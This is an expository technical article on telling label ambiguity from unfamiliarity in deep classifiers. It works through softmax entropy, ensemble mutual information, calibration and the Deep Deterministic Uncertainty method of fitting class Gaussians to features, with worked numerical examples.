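# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in the feature spaces of deep classifiers

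## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and where in a classifier might each appear?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, usually by giving each class a probability. Suppose a classifier has learned to read single handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, and is shown a smudge about halfway between a 4 and a 9, then a photograph of a shoe. No digit is a safe answer for either picture, but the reasons differ. The smudge has more than one plausible label, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The shoe is unambiguous, but it looks like nothing in the training data.

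Aleatoric uncertainty, such as the smudge's, comes from ambiguity in an input's label, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, such as the shoe's, comes from lack of knowledge, and more relevant training data would reduce it. The two terms come from risk analysis and reliability engineering. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) credits Senge and colleagues with bringing the distinction to machine learning in 2014, and Kendall and Gal with bringing it into deep learning for computer vision in 2017.

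Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking how a coin will land and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. The possible answers to both questions are head and tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of reading would tell them how the coin will land.

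If a system must always output a digit, the distinction may not matter, since it will pick the most probable digit either way. It matters when other actions are available, such as paying an annotator for one more label. One annotator would call the smudge a 4 and the next would call it a 9, so its label would be effectively random. Labeling the shoe as "not a digit", an eleventh class, would add new information, and later pictures of shoes would then resemble something in the training set. Choosing which inputs to label in this way is called active learning, and the textbook advice is to choose inputs with high epistemic uncertainty.

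That advice has had mixed results in practice. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on active learning. They found that choosing which inputs to label by total uncertainty, which includes the aleatoric part, worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone, and consistently better on their tabular datasets. They guess that ambiguous inputs tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a label is useful anyway. They also point out that a selection rule can only be as good as the uncertainty estimate it uses, so the estimates may be at fault rather than the principle.

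Both definitions depend on what information is considered. The smudge is ambiguous given its pixels, but a recording of the pen's movement might settle whether the writer meant a 4, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman tie irreducibility to a fixed description of the input. The definition of epistemic uncertainty specifies "relevant" data because another million handwritten digits would teach the network nothing about shoes. The usual wording, "more data", leaves out this condition, and Young (2026) turns that gap into a formal objection to the two-way split in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

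### From picture to probabilities

A deep classifier has two parts. The feature extractor is everything before the final linear layer, and for an input $x$ it computes a vector of numbers $z$, the features. The final linear layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ into probabilities:

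$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\ell_j)}$$

With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives (0.5, 0.5), and a difference of about 4.6 gives (0.99, 0.01). The probabilities add up to one for every input, including the shoe, so softmax cannot output "none of these".

The two natural places to look for uncertainty are the output probabilities and the features $z$ just before them. A typical network has hundreds of features but, for digits, only ten logits, so inputs with very different features can receive identical probabilities. Whatever makes the shoe unusual might be present in $z$ but missing from the output.

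The usual summary of the output is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The prediction (0.5, 0.5) has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and (0.99, 0.01) has 0.056. For ten digits the maximum is 2.303. Softmax entropy means this quantity computed on a single network's output.

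Entropy also lets us check the definitions directly, at least in an artificial setting. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a generative model with computable densities to each of three classes of animal photographs. They then used only images sampled from those models, so Bayes' rule gives the exact label probabilities for every image. A classifier's average loss then splits into the entropy of the true labels (aleatoric) and the gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones (epistemic). The aleatoric part was 0.012 nats, regardless of the amount of training data. For ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, the epistemic part fell from 0.160 nats with 100 training images to 0.026 with 40,000.

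This matches the definitions, although a vision transformer on the same data only went from 0.131 to 0.117. "Reducible" means that more data could reduce the uncertainty of a suitable learner, but a particular network may not benefit. Khorasani and colleagues also used the exact epistemic part to choose images for labelling, which made better use of labels than standard scores that mix the two uncertainties. The textbook advice on active learning therefore holds up better when the estimate is exact, which is consistent with what Hofman and colleagues suspect, that poor estimates are part of the problem.

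Outside such artificial worlds, nobody knows the true label probabilities, and high entropy from a single network can have more than one cause. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) shows this in a controlled experiment. A single model's softmax entropy reached its maximum both at a point where the labels really were mixed and at a point far from the data where the true ambiguity was zero.

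### Splitting entropy with several networks

One established way to separate the causes is to train several networks. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained from different random starts, whose output probabilities one averages. Write $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$ and $\bar p$ for the average over $M$ members. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy of the members}}$$

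The mutual information $I$ is the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement among members. People interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, and the members' expected entropy as aleatoric.

If there are two classes and two members, one predicting (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy 0.693. Each member has entropy 0.325, so the identity gives 0.693 = 0.368 + 0.325, and the disagreement term, 0.368, is more than half of the total. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same, but the identity gives 0.693 = 0 + 0.693, with no disagreement. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished from the average prediction alone.

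*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the label once the model's parameters are known, which here means knowing which member is right. Paplhám and colleagues connect it to prediction error. For a Bayesian model, mutual information equals the expected excess log loss over the best possible predictor, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs. In the first example, suppose one of the two members is exactly right and each is equally likely to be the one. Predicting (0.5, 0.5) has an expected log loss of 0.693 nats per label, the correct member would average 0.325, and the excess is 0.368. A real deep ensemble only approximates this, since its members are whatever training from a few random starts produces.

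Ensembles also take a lot of computation. A five-member ensemble needs five training runs, and five forward passes for every new input. This is the main reason for trying to estimate both kinds of uncertainty with one network.

### Where label ambiguity has a value

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) say in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the members' expected entropy can be read as aleatoric uncertainty only for in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. Inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). For the digit classifier, the smudge is in-distribution, because people do write like that, and the shoe is OOD.

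The condition follows from the definition of conditional probability. Aleatoric uncertainty at $x$ is the entropy of the true label distribution $p(y \mid x)$, and

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)}.$$

If the source of handwritten digits never produces shoes, then for the shoe both the numerator and the denominator are zero, and the ratio is undefined. We can ask how often writers who produced this smudge meant a 4, but no writer produced the shoe, so the same question has no answer for it. The network will still output ten probabilities for the shoe, but their entropy doesn't estimate any ambiguity.

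This means we have to establish that an input is in-distribution before we can treat its softmax entropy as a measure of ambiguity. The division isn't perfectly sharp, because the source can produce some inputs very rarely. For example, a badly distorted 4 in an unusual handwriting style has a well-defined label distribution but might have few neighbours in the training set, in which case it carries both kinds of uncertainty.

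### Scoring the two signals

Researchers test whether a score can detect OOD inputs by checking how well it separates a group of them from a group of in-distribution inputs. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If two digits have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.4 and two shoes have 0.3 and 0.9, the shoe has the higher score in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

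AUROC measures how well scores rank examples, not whether their values are sensible. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed Gaussian noise to an MNIST classifier and found that it gave the top class an average probability of 91%, which is far too high for an input that contains no digit. This probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received an even higher one. The AUROC also depended on the choice of OOD group, and was 0.99 for uniform noise and 0.85 for printed characters.

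Whether the probabilities make sense as numbers is a question of calibration. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each bin by its share of the predictions:

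$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If only 70 of those 100 predictions were correct, their bin would have a gap of 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) caution in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the value depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

Calibration matters because softmax entropy can measure ambiguity only if the predicted probabilities are roughly right. If a network outputs (0.99, 0.01) on smudges that people split evenly between two digits, its entropy is 0.056 nats when it should be 0.693. Guo and colleagues found this sort of overconfidence in modern networks, including a 110-layer residual network whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. But a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't ensure that entropy measures ambiguity. On a test set with equal numbers of each digit,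 a model that outputs 0.1 for every class has an ECE of zero, yet its entropy is 2.303 nats for both the clearest 7 and a smudge. A model with a low ECE on digits may also be poorly calibrated on images of shoes.

### The claim under test

The feature density $q(z)$ of an input is the probability density of its features under a model fitted to the features of the training data, such as one with a Gaussian for each class. Density can indicate familiarity only if unfamiliar inputs get unusual features. It fails under feature collapse, when a feature extractor maps distinct inputs, including unfamiliar ones, to nearly the same features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem for certain feature extractors.

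Mukhoti and colleagues propose estimating both uncertainties from one network, using feature density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Their argument for density starts from the requirement that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high for an input unlike the training data and fall once the model is trained on that input. For a network trained on digits, a shoe whose features lie far from those of every digit has low density, which indicates high epistemic uncertainty. After training on shoes, its density would be high.

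If the proposal is right, the digit classifier should give a clear 7 high density and low entropy, and the smudge high density and high entropy. The shoe should have low density, and its entropy could be anything, so one should ignore it. The split works only if density is lower for shoes than for both clear digits and smudges, and entropy is higher for smudges than for clear digits.

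## Why does softmax entropy follow label ambiguity but not unfamiliarity?

Softmax entropy can measure ambiguity because classifiers are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, the log loss averaged over the training examples. Suppose people label a smudge 4 half the time and 9 half the time. If the network outputs (0.9, 0.1) for the two digits, its loss is 0.105 nats when the label is 4 and 2.303 when it is 9, for an average of 1.204. If it outputs (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.693 either way, and no other output has a lower average.

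The same holds for any label frequencies. Write $\pi_k$ for the true frequency of class $k$ at some input and $p_k$ for the network's probability. The expected loss at that input is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k = H(\pi) + \sum_k \pi_k \log \frac{\pi_k}{p_k}.$$

The network cannot change $H(\pi)$. The remaining sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p = \pi$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is smallest only when the network predicts the true frequencies. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. At the minimum, softmax entropy equals $H(\pi)$, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues rely on this argument when they measure ambiguity from the softmax layer.

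The argument depends on having many labels for the same input, but most training sets have one label per image. If a smudge appears once, labelled 4, its training loss is lowest when the network puts all the probability on 4. The network can learn (0.5, 0.5) only from similar smudges, some of them labelled 9. The training set must contain enough of these, and the network must give them all similar outputs instead of memorising each label. If it memorises the labels, it will be overconfident on new smudges.

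Temperature scaling partly corrects overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a single number $T$, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. With $T = 2$, an output of (0.99, 0.01) becomes about (0.91, 0.09), and its entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.305 nats. Mukhoti and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and temperature scaling reduced the networks' expected calibration error from 2.29 to 0.85 percentage points.

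But one temperature has to serve every input. If a smudge and a clear 4 have the same logits, they will still have the same entropy after scaling. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, make a more general point, that standard calibration can't change which inputs rank as more uncertain than others. (This is strictly true of temperature scaling only with two classes. With more, the order can shift somewhat.)

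### Comparing entropy with human disagreement

Checking how close real networks get to the true label frequencies requires images that many people have labelled. Hofman and colleagues call such data "first-order data", because each input comes with a distribution over labels, and their benchmark includes three such datasets. MiceBone has 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres with about 15 annotations each, QualityMRI has 310 magnetic resonance scans of varying quality, and Synthetic has computer-generated circles and ellipses, some of which blend two shapes or colours.

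They trained three types of ten-member ensemble on each dataset, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. They then measured the total variation distance between the ensemble's mean prediction and the annotators' votes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, so (0.7, 0.3) is 0.2 away from (0.5, 0.5). The average distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.30, which is a large error for estimating ambiguity. Some of it is noise in the votes. If an image is evenly split between two classes, the votes of 15 annotators will on average be about 0.10 away from an even split. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the error, since most images are presumably less ambiguous than that, and clearer images have less noisy votes.

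The benchmark scores an ensemble's probabilities rather than the entropy of one network. A network could get the probabilities wrong and still rank images correctly by ambiguity. To test the ranking, Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three architecture families, using one label per training image. They compared each network's softmax entropy with the entropy of human votes on two test sets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FER+ has 3,572 test images of faces, and up to ten people labeled each face with one of eight emotions.

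The Spearman correlation between softmax entropy and human disagreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H, depending on the network. On FER+ it was between 0.42 and 0.55. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks gave 0.36 and 0.57, only slightly higher than the best single network. So softmax entropy rises with human disagreement, but not reliably enough to pick out individual ambiguous images.

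Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on another result, that on 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks chose the same class while the annotators were divided. This is less serious than it sounds, because "divided" includes images on which only one annotator out of 51 disagreed, possibly by a stray click. One such vote gives an entropy of 0.042 on their scale from 0 to 1, more than half of the dataset's average of 0.075. Eight networks can also all choose "cat" while each gives "dog" a probability of 0.4, and their entropies would then reflect the ambiguity.

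Stray clicks probably lower the correlation too, since they shuffle the order of images that nobody finds ambiguous. Ties have a smaller effect. Annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images, which all tie at zero entropy, but this alone would only reduce the highest possible correlation to about 0.98. The better result on FER+ is consistent with stray clicks being partly responsible, because people disagree far more about facial expressions than about photographs of trucks and frogs. Singh and Pakrashi point to another difference, that the FER+ training labels were majority votes and the CIFAR-10 ones weren't.

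More elaborate uncertainty methods don't do much better. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran 18 methods on ImageNet and compared their scores with the entropy of labels from several annotators. Almost all the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. If ensembles and Bayesian methods have roughly the same weakness as a plain softmax network, the cause is probably something they share, and single-label training is an obvious candidate.

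Experiments that change the training labels support this explanation. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), which introduced CIFAR-10H, fine-tuned pretrained networks on either human label distributions or single labels. Training on the distributions gave lower cross-entropy against human labels for held-out images. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-S, where annotators gave probabilities for up to two classes per image. Networks trained on the full distributions had consistently low confidence on the images that people found uncertain. In networks trained only on the majority label, confidence no longer visibly aligned with human uncertainty.

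We would expect this from a proper scoring rule. Networks' predictions match the label frequencies more closely when the training data contains those frequencies than when it contains single labels, which convey them only indirectly.

### Outputs far from the training data

For unfamiliar inputs the problem is more basic than noisy labels. The expected training loss is an average over the inputs that the data source produces,

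$$L = \int p(x)\, \ell(x)\, dx,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the expected loss at input $x$ and $p(x)$ is the density of inputs. If the source never produces shoes, then $p(x) = 0$ for the shoe and its output has no effect on $L$. One network could give the shoe (0.99, 0.01) and another (0.5, 0.5), and both could have the lowest possible loss on digits. More digits, or more careful labels for them, wouldn't settle which output the shoe gets.

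For an input unlike its training data, a network's output depends on its architecture, its random initialization and how the function it learned extends beyond that data. The output is often overconfident. Consider a classifier with one input number $x$, a logit difference of $2x$, and training data between −2 and 2. At $x = 2$, the edge of the data, it gives the top class a probability of 0.98. At $x = 10$, where it has no data, the probability is only about two billionths below 1. Heiss and colleagues report that the softmax outputs of modern networks are also often overconfident far from the training data.

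Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the contrast between ambiguity and unfamiliarity with five small networks trained on one-dimensional data with two labels. Both labels occur for inputs between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5, and there are no data between −2 and 2. In the two ambiguous regions, all five networks have high softmax entropy. In the gap, the networks disagree, and their entropies can be anywhere from low to high. The ensemble's mutual information is high only in the gap, while its predictive entropy is high there and in the ambiguous regions.

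They found similar variation in large networks when they trained 30 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. The distribution of softmax entropies over these images differed considerably between networks, although all 30 had the same architecture and training data.

Mukhoti and colleagues found that the variance of softmax entropy across networks grows with epistemic uncertainty only up to a point, and falls again when mutual information is very high. This makes sense because mutual information can only approach its maximum if every network in the ensemble is nearly certain and the networks choose different classes. Their entropies are then all close to zero, so they vary little. For such an input, any one network's entropy would be misleadingly low, and training another network would reveal the problem only if one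 compared the two predictions.

### Why disagreement implies low entropy in some member

Mukhoti and colleagues also prove a general result, their Proposition 5.2. It compares two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that have similar predictive entropy under an ensemble but different mutual information. Write $\bar H_i$ for the predictive entropy at $x_i$, $I_i$ for the mutual information and $H_m(x_i)$ for the softmax entropy of member $m$. Suppose that

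$$I_1 > I_2 + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar H_1 - \bar H_2| \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ at least zero. Then at least one member has

$$H_m(x_1) < H_m(x_2) - (\delta - \varepsilon).$$

When $\delta \ge \varepsilon$, this member gives lower softmax entropy to $x_1$, the input on which the ensemble disagrees more.

For the proof, let $A_i$ be the average of $H_m(x_i)$ over the members. The entropy decomposition from the opening section then reads $\bar H_i = I_i + A_i$. Subtracting the equation for $x_2$ from the one for $x_1$ gives

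$$A_1 - A_2 = (\bar H_1 - \bar H_2) - (I_1 - I_2) < \varepsilon - \delta.$$

The left side is the average of $H_m(x_1) - H_m(x_2)$ over members. If this difference were at least $\varepsilon - \delta$ for every member, its average would be too, which contradicts the inequality. So the difference is below $\varepsilon - \delta$ for at least one member, as claimed. Mukhoti and colleagues state the result for a probability distribution over trained networks, where the same reasoning shows that the difference is below $\varepsilon - \delta$ for a set of networks with positive probability.

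The two-member example from the opening section shows the size of the effect. Let $x_1$ be the shoe, with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and $x_2$ the smudge, with (0.5, 0.5) from both members. The predictive entropies are equal, so $\varepsilon = 0$, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats for the shoe and zero for the smudge. Some member must therefore give the shoe an entropy at least 0.368 nats lower than the smudge's. Both members do, with 0.325 nats for the shoe and 0.693 for the smudge, so the entropy of either one trained alone would have ranked the smudge as more uncertain.

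However, the proposition guarantees this only for some members. Suppose both members predict (0.7, 0.3) for the smudge, which has an entropy of 0.611. For the shoe, one predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0.9, 0.1). The average prediction for the shoe is also (0.7, 0.3), so the predictive entropies are equal, and the shoe has higher mutual information (0.102 against zero). The member that predicts (0.9, 0.1) gives the shoe lower entropy than the smudge, as the proposition requires. But the member that predicts (0.5, 0.5) gives the shoe higher entropy (0.693) and so ranks the two inputs correctly, and someone who trains only one network can't tell which kind they have.

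The condition on predictive entropy also matters. A clear 7 has almost no predictive entropy, so the proposition gives no reason to expect softmax entropy to fail at separating it from a shoe. Every member might give the shoe higher entropy. The result is about telling unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, and it depends on the ensemble's mutual information being a good measure of epistemic uncertainty.

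### The case for softmax entropy

Even so, softmax entropy often detects OOD inputs fairly well. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that softmax-based scores reach AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. If outputs on unfamiliar inputs were arbitrary, we would expect AUROCs near 0.5. Pearce et al. attribute the better results to two tendencies of trained networks that the loss doesn't directly require.

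The final layer tends to arrange its classes evenly. Each class has a weight vector $w_k$ in feature space, and in trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and point about as far from one another as possible. This leaves a relatively large region near the decision boundaries, where entropy is high and an unfamiliar input might fall. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on three MNIST digits with the final weights frozen in various positions, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Accuracy on digits was around 99.5% for every arrangement, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spread or free to train.

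The other tendency is that deep networks filter out whatever doesn't help to distinguish the training classes. A shoe contains few of the strokes that separate a 4 from a 9, so it tends to produce weaker features, or unusual combinations of them. Ignoring the constant, the logit for class $k$ is

$$w_k^\top z = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the features and the class's weight vector. Halving the length of $z$ halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2 and changes (0.99, 0.01) to (0.91, 0.09). Features that don't line up with any class also tend to raise the entropy, provided the weight vectors are evenly spread.

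Pearce and colleagues looked for this filtering by feeding more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels to a network trained on digits of that size. The patterns it classified most confidently were noisy but contained recognisable traces of digits. They argue that low-dimensional plots are misleading because a network with one or two inputs has no features to extract. They add that outliers in such plots are often scaled-up training points, whereas pixel values have a fixed range.

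The objection about magnification doesn't apply to the five-network illustration, because its gap lies between the training data rather than beyond them. The objection about missing features does apply to it, but the 30 networks tested on SVHN had plenty of features to extract and their entropies still varied a lot. The two findings are compatible, since unfamiliar images can have higher entropy than typical training images on average while the amount depends heavily on the network.

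Pearce and colleagues also compared entropy with feature density. They trained ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD inputs. The mean AUROC was 0.884 for softmax entropy and 0.926 for density, which scored higher on all five datasets. They attribute density's remaining 0.074 shortfall from a perfect score to overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which no score computed from those features could fix. With networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other datasets, entropy reached 0.995 and density 1.000. So entropy captures some unfamiliarity, and with good features it leaves little room for improvement on these tests.

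But Mukhoti and colleagues argue that because the tests contain few ambiguous images, they hide the confusion between the two kinds of uncertainty. If aleatoric uncertainty is known to be low, high entropy must have another cause, so entropy can measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose every shoe has higher entropy than every clear digit but lower entropy than every smudge. Then the same network has an AUROC for detecting shoes of 1 if all the digits in the test set are clear, 0.9 if one in ten is a smudge, and 0.5 if half are.

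CIFAR-10, one of the five datasets, seems close to the easy case. The average vote entropy in CIFAR-10H is only 7.5% of its maximum, and some of that may come from stray clicks. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets have low aleatoric uncertainty. They also list ambiguity among the causes of failure, because unfamiliar images stand out less when a network correctly gives ambiguous training images high entropy. Their results are therefore good evidence that softmax entropy can separate unfamiliar images from clear ones, but not that it can separate them from ambiguous ones. That is why Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a test set with many ambiguous digits.

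## How is feature density measured, and why is it kept separate from the classifier's output?

Softmax entropy doesn't reliably separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, so Mukhoti and colleagues measure unfamiliarity from the features instead. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss and then fits a simple density model to the features of the training data. The classifier still supplies the softmax entropy. The main change to training is the use of spectral normalisation in the feature extractor, a residual network, to limit how far each layer can stretch its input.

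### The procedure

The density model is Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), which describes the features of each class with one Gaussian. After training the classifier, one runs the training set through the feature extractor once. For each class $c$, with $n_c$ of the $N$ training inputs, one then computes

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c-1}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

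The mean $\mu_c$ is the centre of the class, the covariance $\Sigma_c$ measures how widely its features spread in each direction, and $\pi_c$ is its frequency. Fitting these parameters requires no gradient steps or OOD examples. The labels already assign each point to a Gaussian, so the fit avoids the many passes usually needed to infer those assignments in a general mixture of Gaussians.

The feature density of a new input is the weighted sum of the Gaussians at its features,

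$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where, for $d$ features,

$$\log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\tfrac12\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c + d\log 2\pi\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ is from the class mean relative to the class's spread. A distance of 3 along a direction with a standard deviation of 3 counts the same as a distance of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1.

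DDU then needs a threshold for "low" density, which Mukhoti and colleagues take from the training data. They describe it as the "99% quantile", which must mean the density that 99% of training inputs exceed, since the literal reading would reject almost the whole training set. If a new input falls below the threshold, DDU labels it OOD and ignores its softmax entropy. If it passes, high entropy means that it is ambiguous and low entropy that it is clear. (The paper's Algorithm 1 has this the right way round. The inequality in its code listing is reversed and would label the most familiar inputs OOD.)

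An example with two features and two equally common classes shows all the possible outcomes. Let the class means be (0, 0) and (4, 0) and both covariances be the identity matrix, so Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance. If the training features follow this model, about 99% of them have a log density above −7.

| Features | Log density | Entropy (nats) | DDU's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.5 | near 0 | clear |
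| (2, 0) | −3.8 | 0.693 | ambiguous |
| (0, 8) | −34.5 | near 0 | OOD |
| (2, 8) | −35.8 | 0.693 | OOD |

The entropies come from Bayes' rule. The difference between the two classes' log densities at $z = (z_1, z_2)$ is

$$\log\frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_1,I)}{\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_2,I)} = 8 - 4z_1,$$

which a final linear layer can compute exactly. It is 8 at both (0, 0) and (0, 8), so both points get a probability of 0.9997 for the first class. The second feature doesn't help to tell the classes apart, so it has no effect on the output, however strange its value. The density uses both features. At (−8, 0) the input is just as unfamiliar as at (0, 8), but the difference is 40 and the classifier is even more certain than at the class mean.

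The ambiguous point's log density is also 1.3 nats lower than the clear point's. This difference is small compared with the 32-nat drop at (0, 8), but it would grow if the class means were farther apart.

### Why one model doesn't do both jobs

The softmax layer in this example is kept because of what Mukhoti and colleagues call objective mismatch, even though the Gaussians give both the density and, through Bayes' rule, the class probabilities. Their Proposition 5.3 states that a classifier is well calibrated when it maximises the average of $\log p(y \mid z)$, that a density model is best when it maximises the average of $\log q(z)$, and that a mixture with one component per class may be unable to do both.

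GDA maximises the sum of the two, because

$$\log q(y,z) = \log q(y \mid z) + \log q(z).$$

At the maximum of a sum, a small change to the Gaussians may still improve one term while making the other worse by the same amount. The two objectives share an optimum if the features of each class are Gaussian, as in the four-point example, because the true distribution is then best for both. The classes in that example overlap, so a shared optimum does not require perfectly separated classes, contrary to what Mukhoti and colleagues say when discussing their proof. But real features are rarely exactly Gaussian, so maximizing the sum usually means a compromise between the two objectives.

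An example with two-dimensional points from three Gaussian clusters, in which 4% of the labels are wrong, illustrates the compromise between predicting labels and describing the positions of the points. The points with a given label are no longer Gaussian, since a few of them sit in the other clusters. Gaussians fitted only to predict labels had an average log loss of 0.179 nats on the labels and 5.300 on the positions. They had to overlap widely to express the label noise, so they described the positions poorly. Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) described the positions well, with a loss of 4.758, compared with 4.707 for a mixture fitted to the positions alone. But its loss on the labels was higher, at 0.217, and it was overconfident, with almost no entropy at a point where the label-fitted model had a lot.

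The effect also appears in a large network. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network with wide layers, on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalisation, and compared class probabilities from the softmax layer with those from the fitted Gaussians. Accuracy was almost equal, at 95.97% for the softmax and 95.88% for the Gaussians, but the expected calibration error before temperature scaling was 2.23 percentage points for the softmax and 4.12 for the Gaussians.

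The 4.12 also equals the Gaussian model's error rate, 100 − 95.88. A classifier that gave every image a confidence of 100% would get the same figure. So the Gaussian model probably gave almost 100% confidence to every image, including those it misclassified, and its entropy would have been close to zero throughout. This can happen because small differences between the classes' Gaussians add up over hundreds of features, and a gap of 10 nats in log density is enough for a probability of 0.99995.

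The comparison doesn't test whether temperature scaling would also help the Gaussian probabilities. It might remove much of their overconfidence, but it would amount to fitting a second model for the labels when the softmax layer already provides one. Keeping the density separate from the softmax output also lets temperature scaling improve the entropy without changing the density.

The softmax layer also cannot easily replace the separate density estimate. Mukhoti and colleagues compare DDU with an energy-based method that uses $\log\sum_k \exp(\ell_k)$, computed from the logits, as an unnormalised log density. In the four-point example, logits of $4-2z_1$ and $2z_1-4$ give the right class probabilities. However, the score is 4.0 at both the class mean (0, 0) and the unfamiliar point (0, 8), and it rises to 20 at the other unfamiliar point, (−8, 0). Adding the same function of $z$ to both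 logits would change the score but not the probabilities, so the training loss does not push the score to match the density. The score works better on real images than this example suggests, but in Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests it detected OOD images only about as well as softmax entropy.

### Earlier uses of feature density

Fitting Gaussians to a classifier's features was not new. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

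$$M(x) = \max_c\; -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

All the classes share one covariance $\Sigma$. Lee and colleagues justify this choice by a link between GDA and softmax. When the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms cancel in Bayes' rule and the class probabilities become a softmax of linear scores with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c.$$

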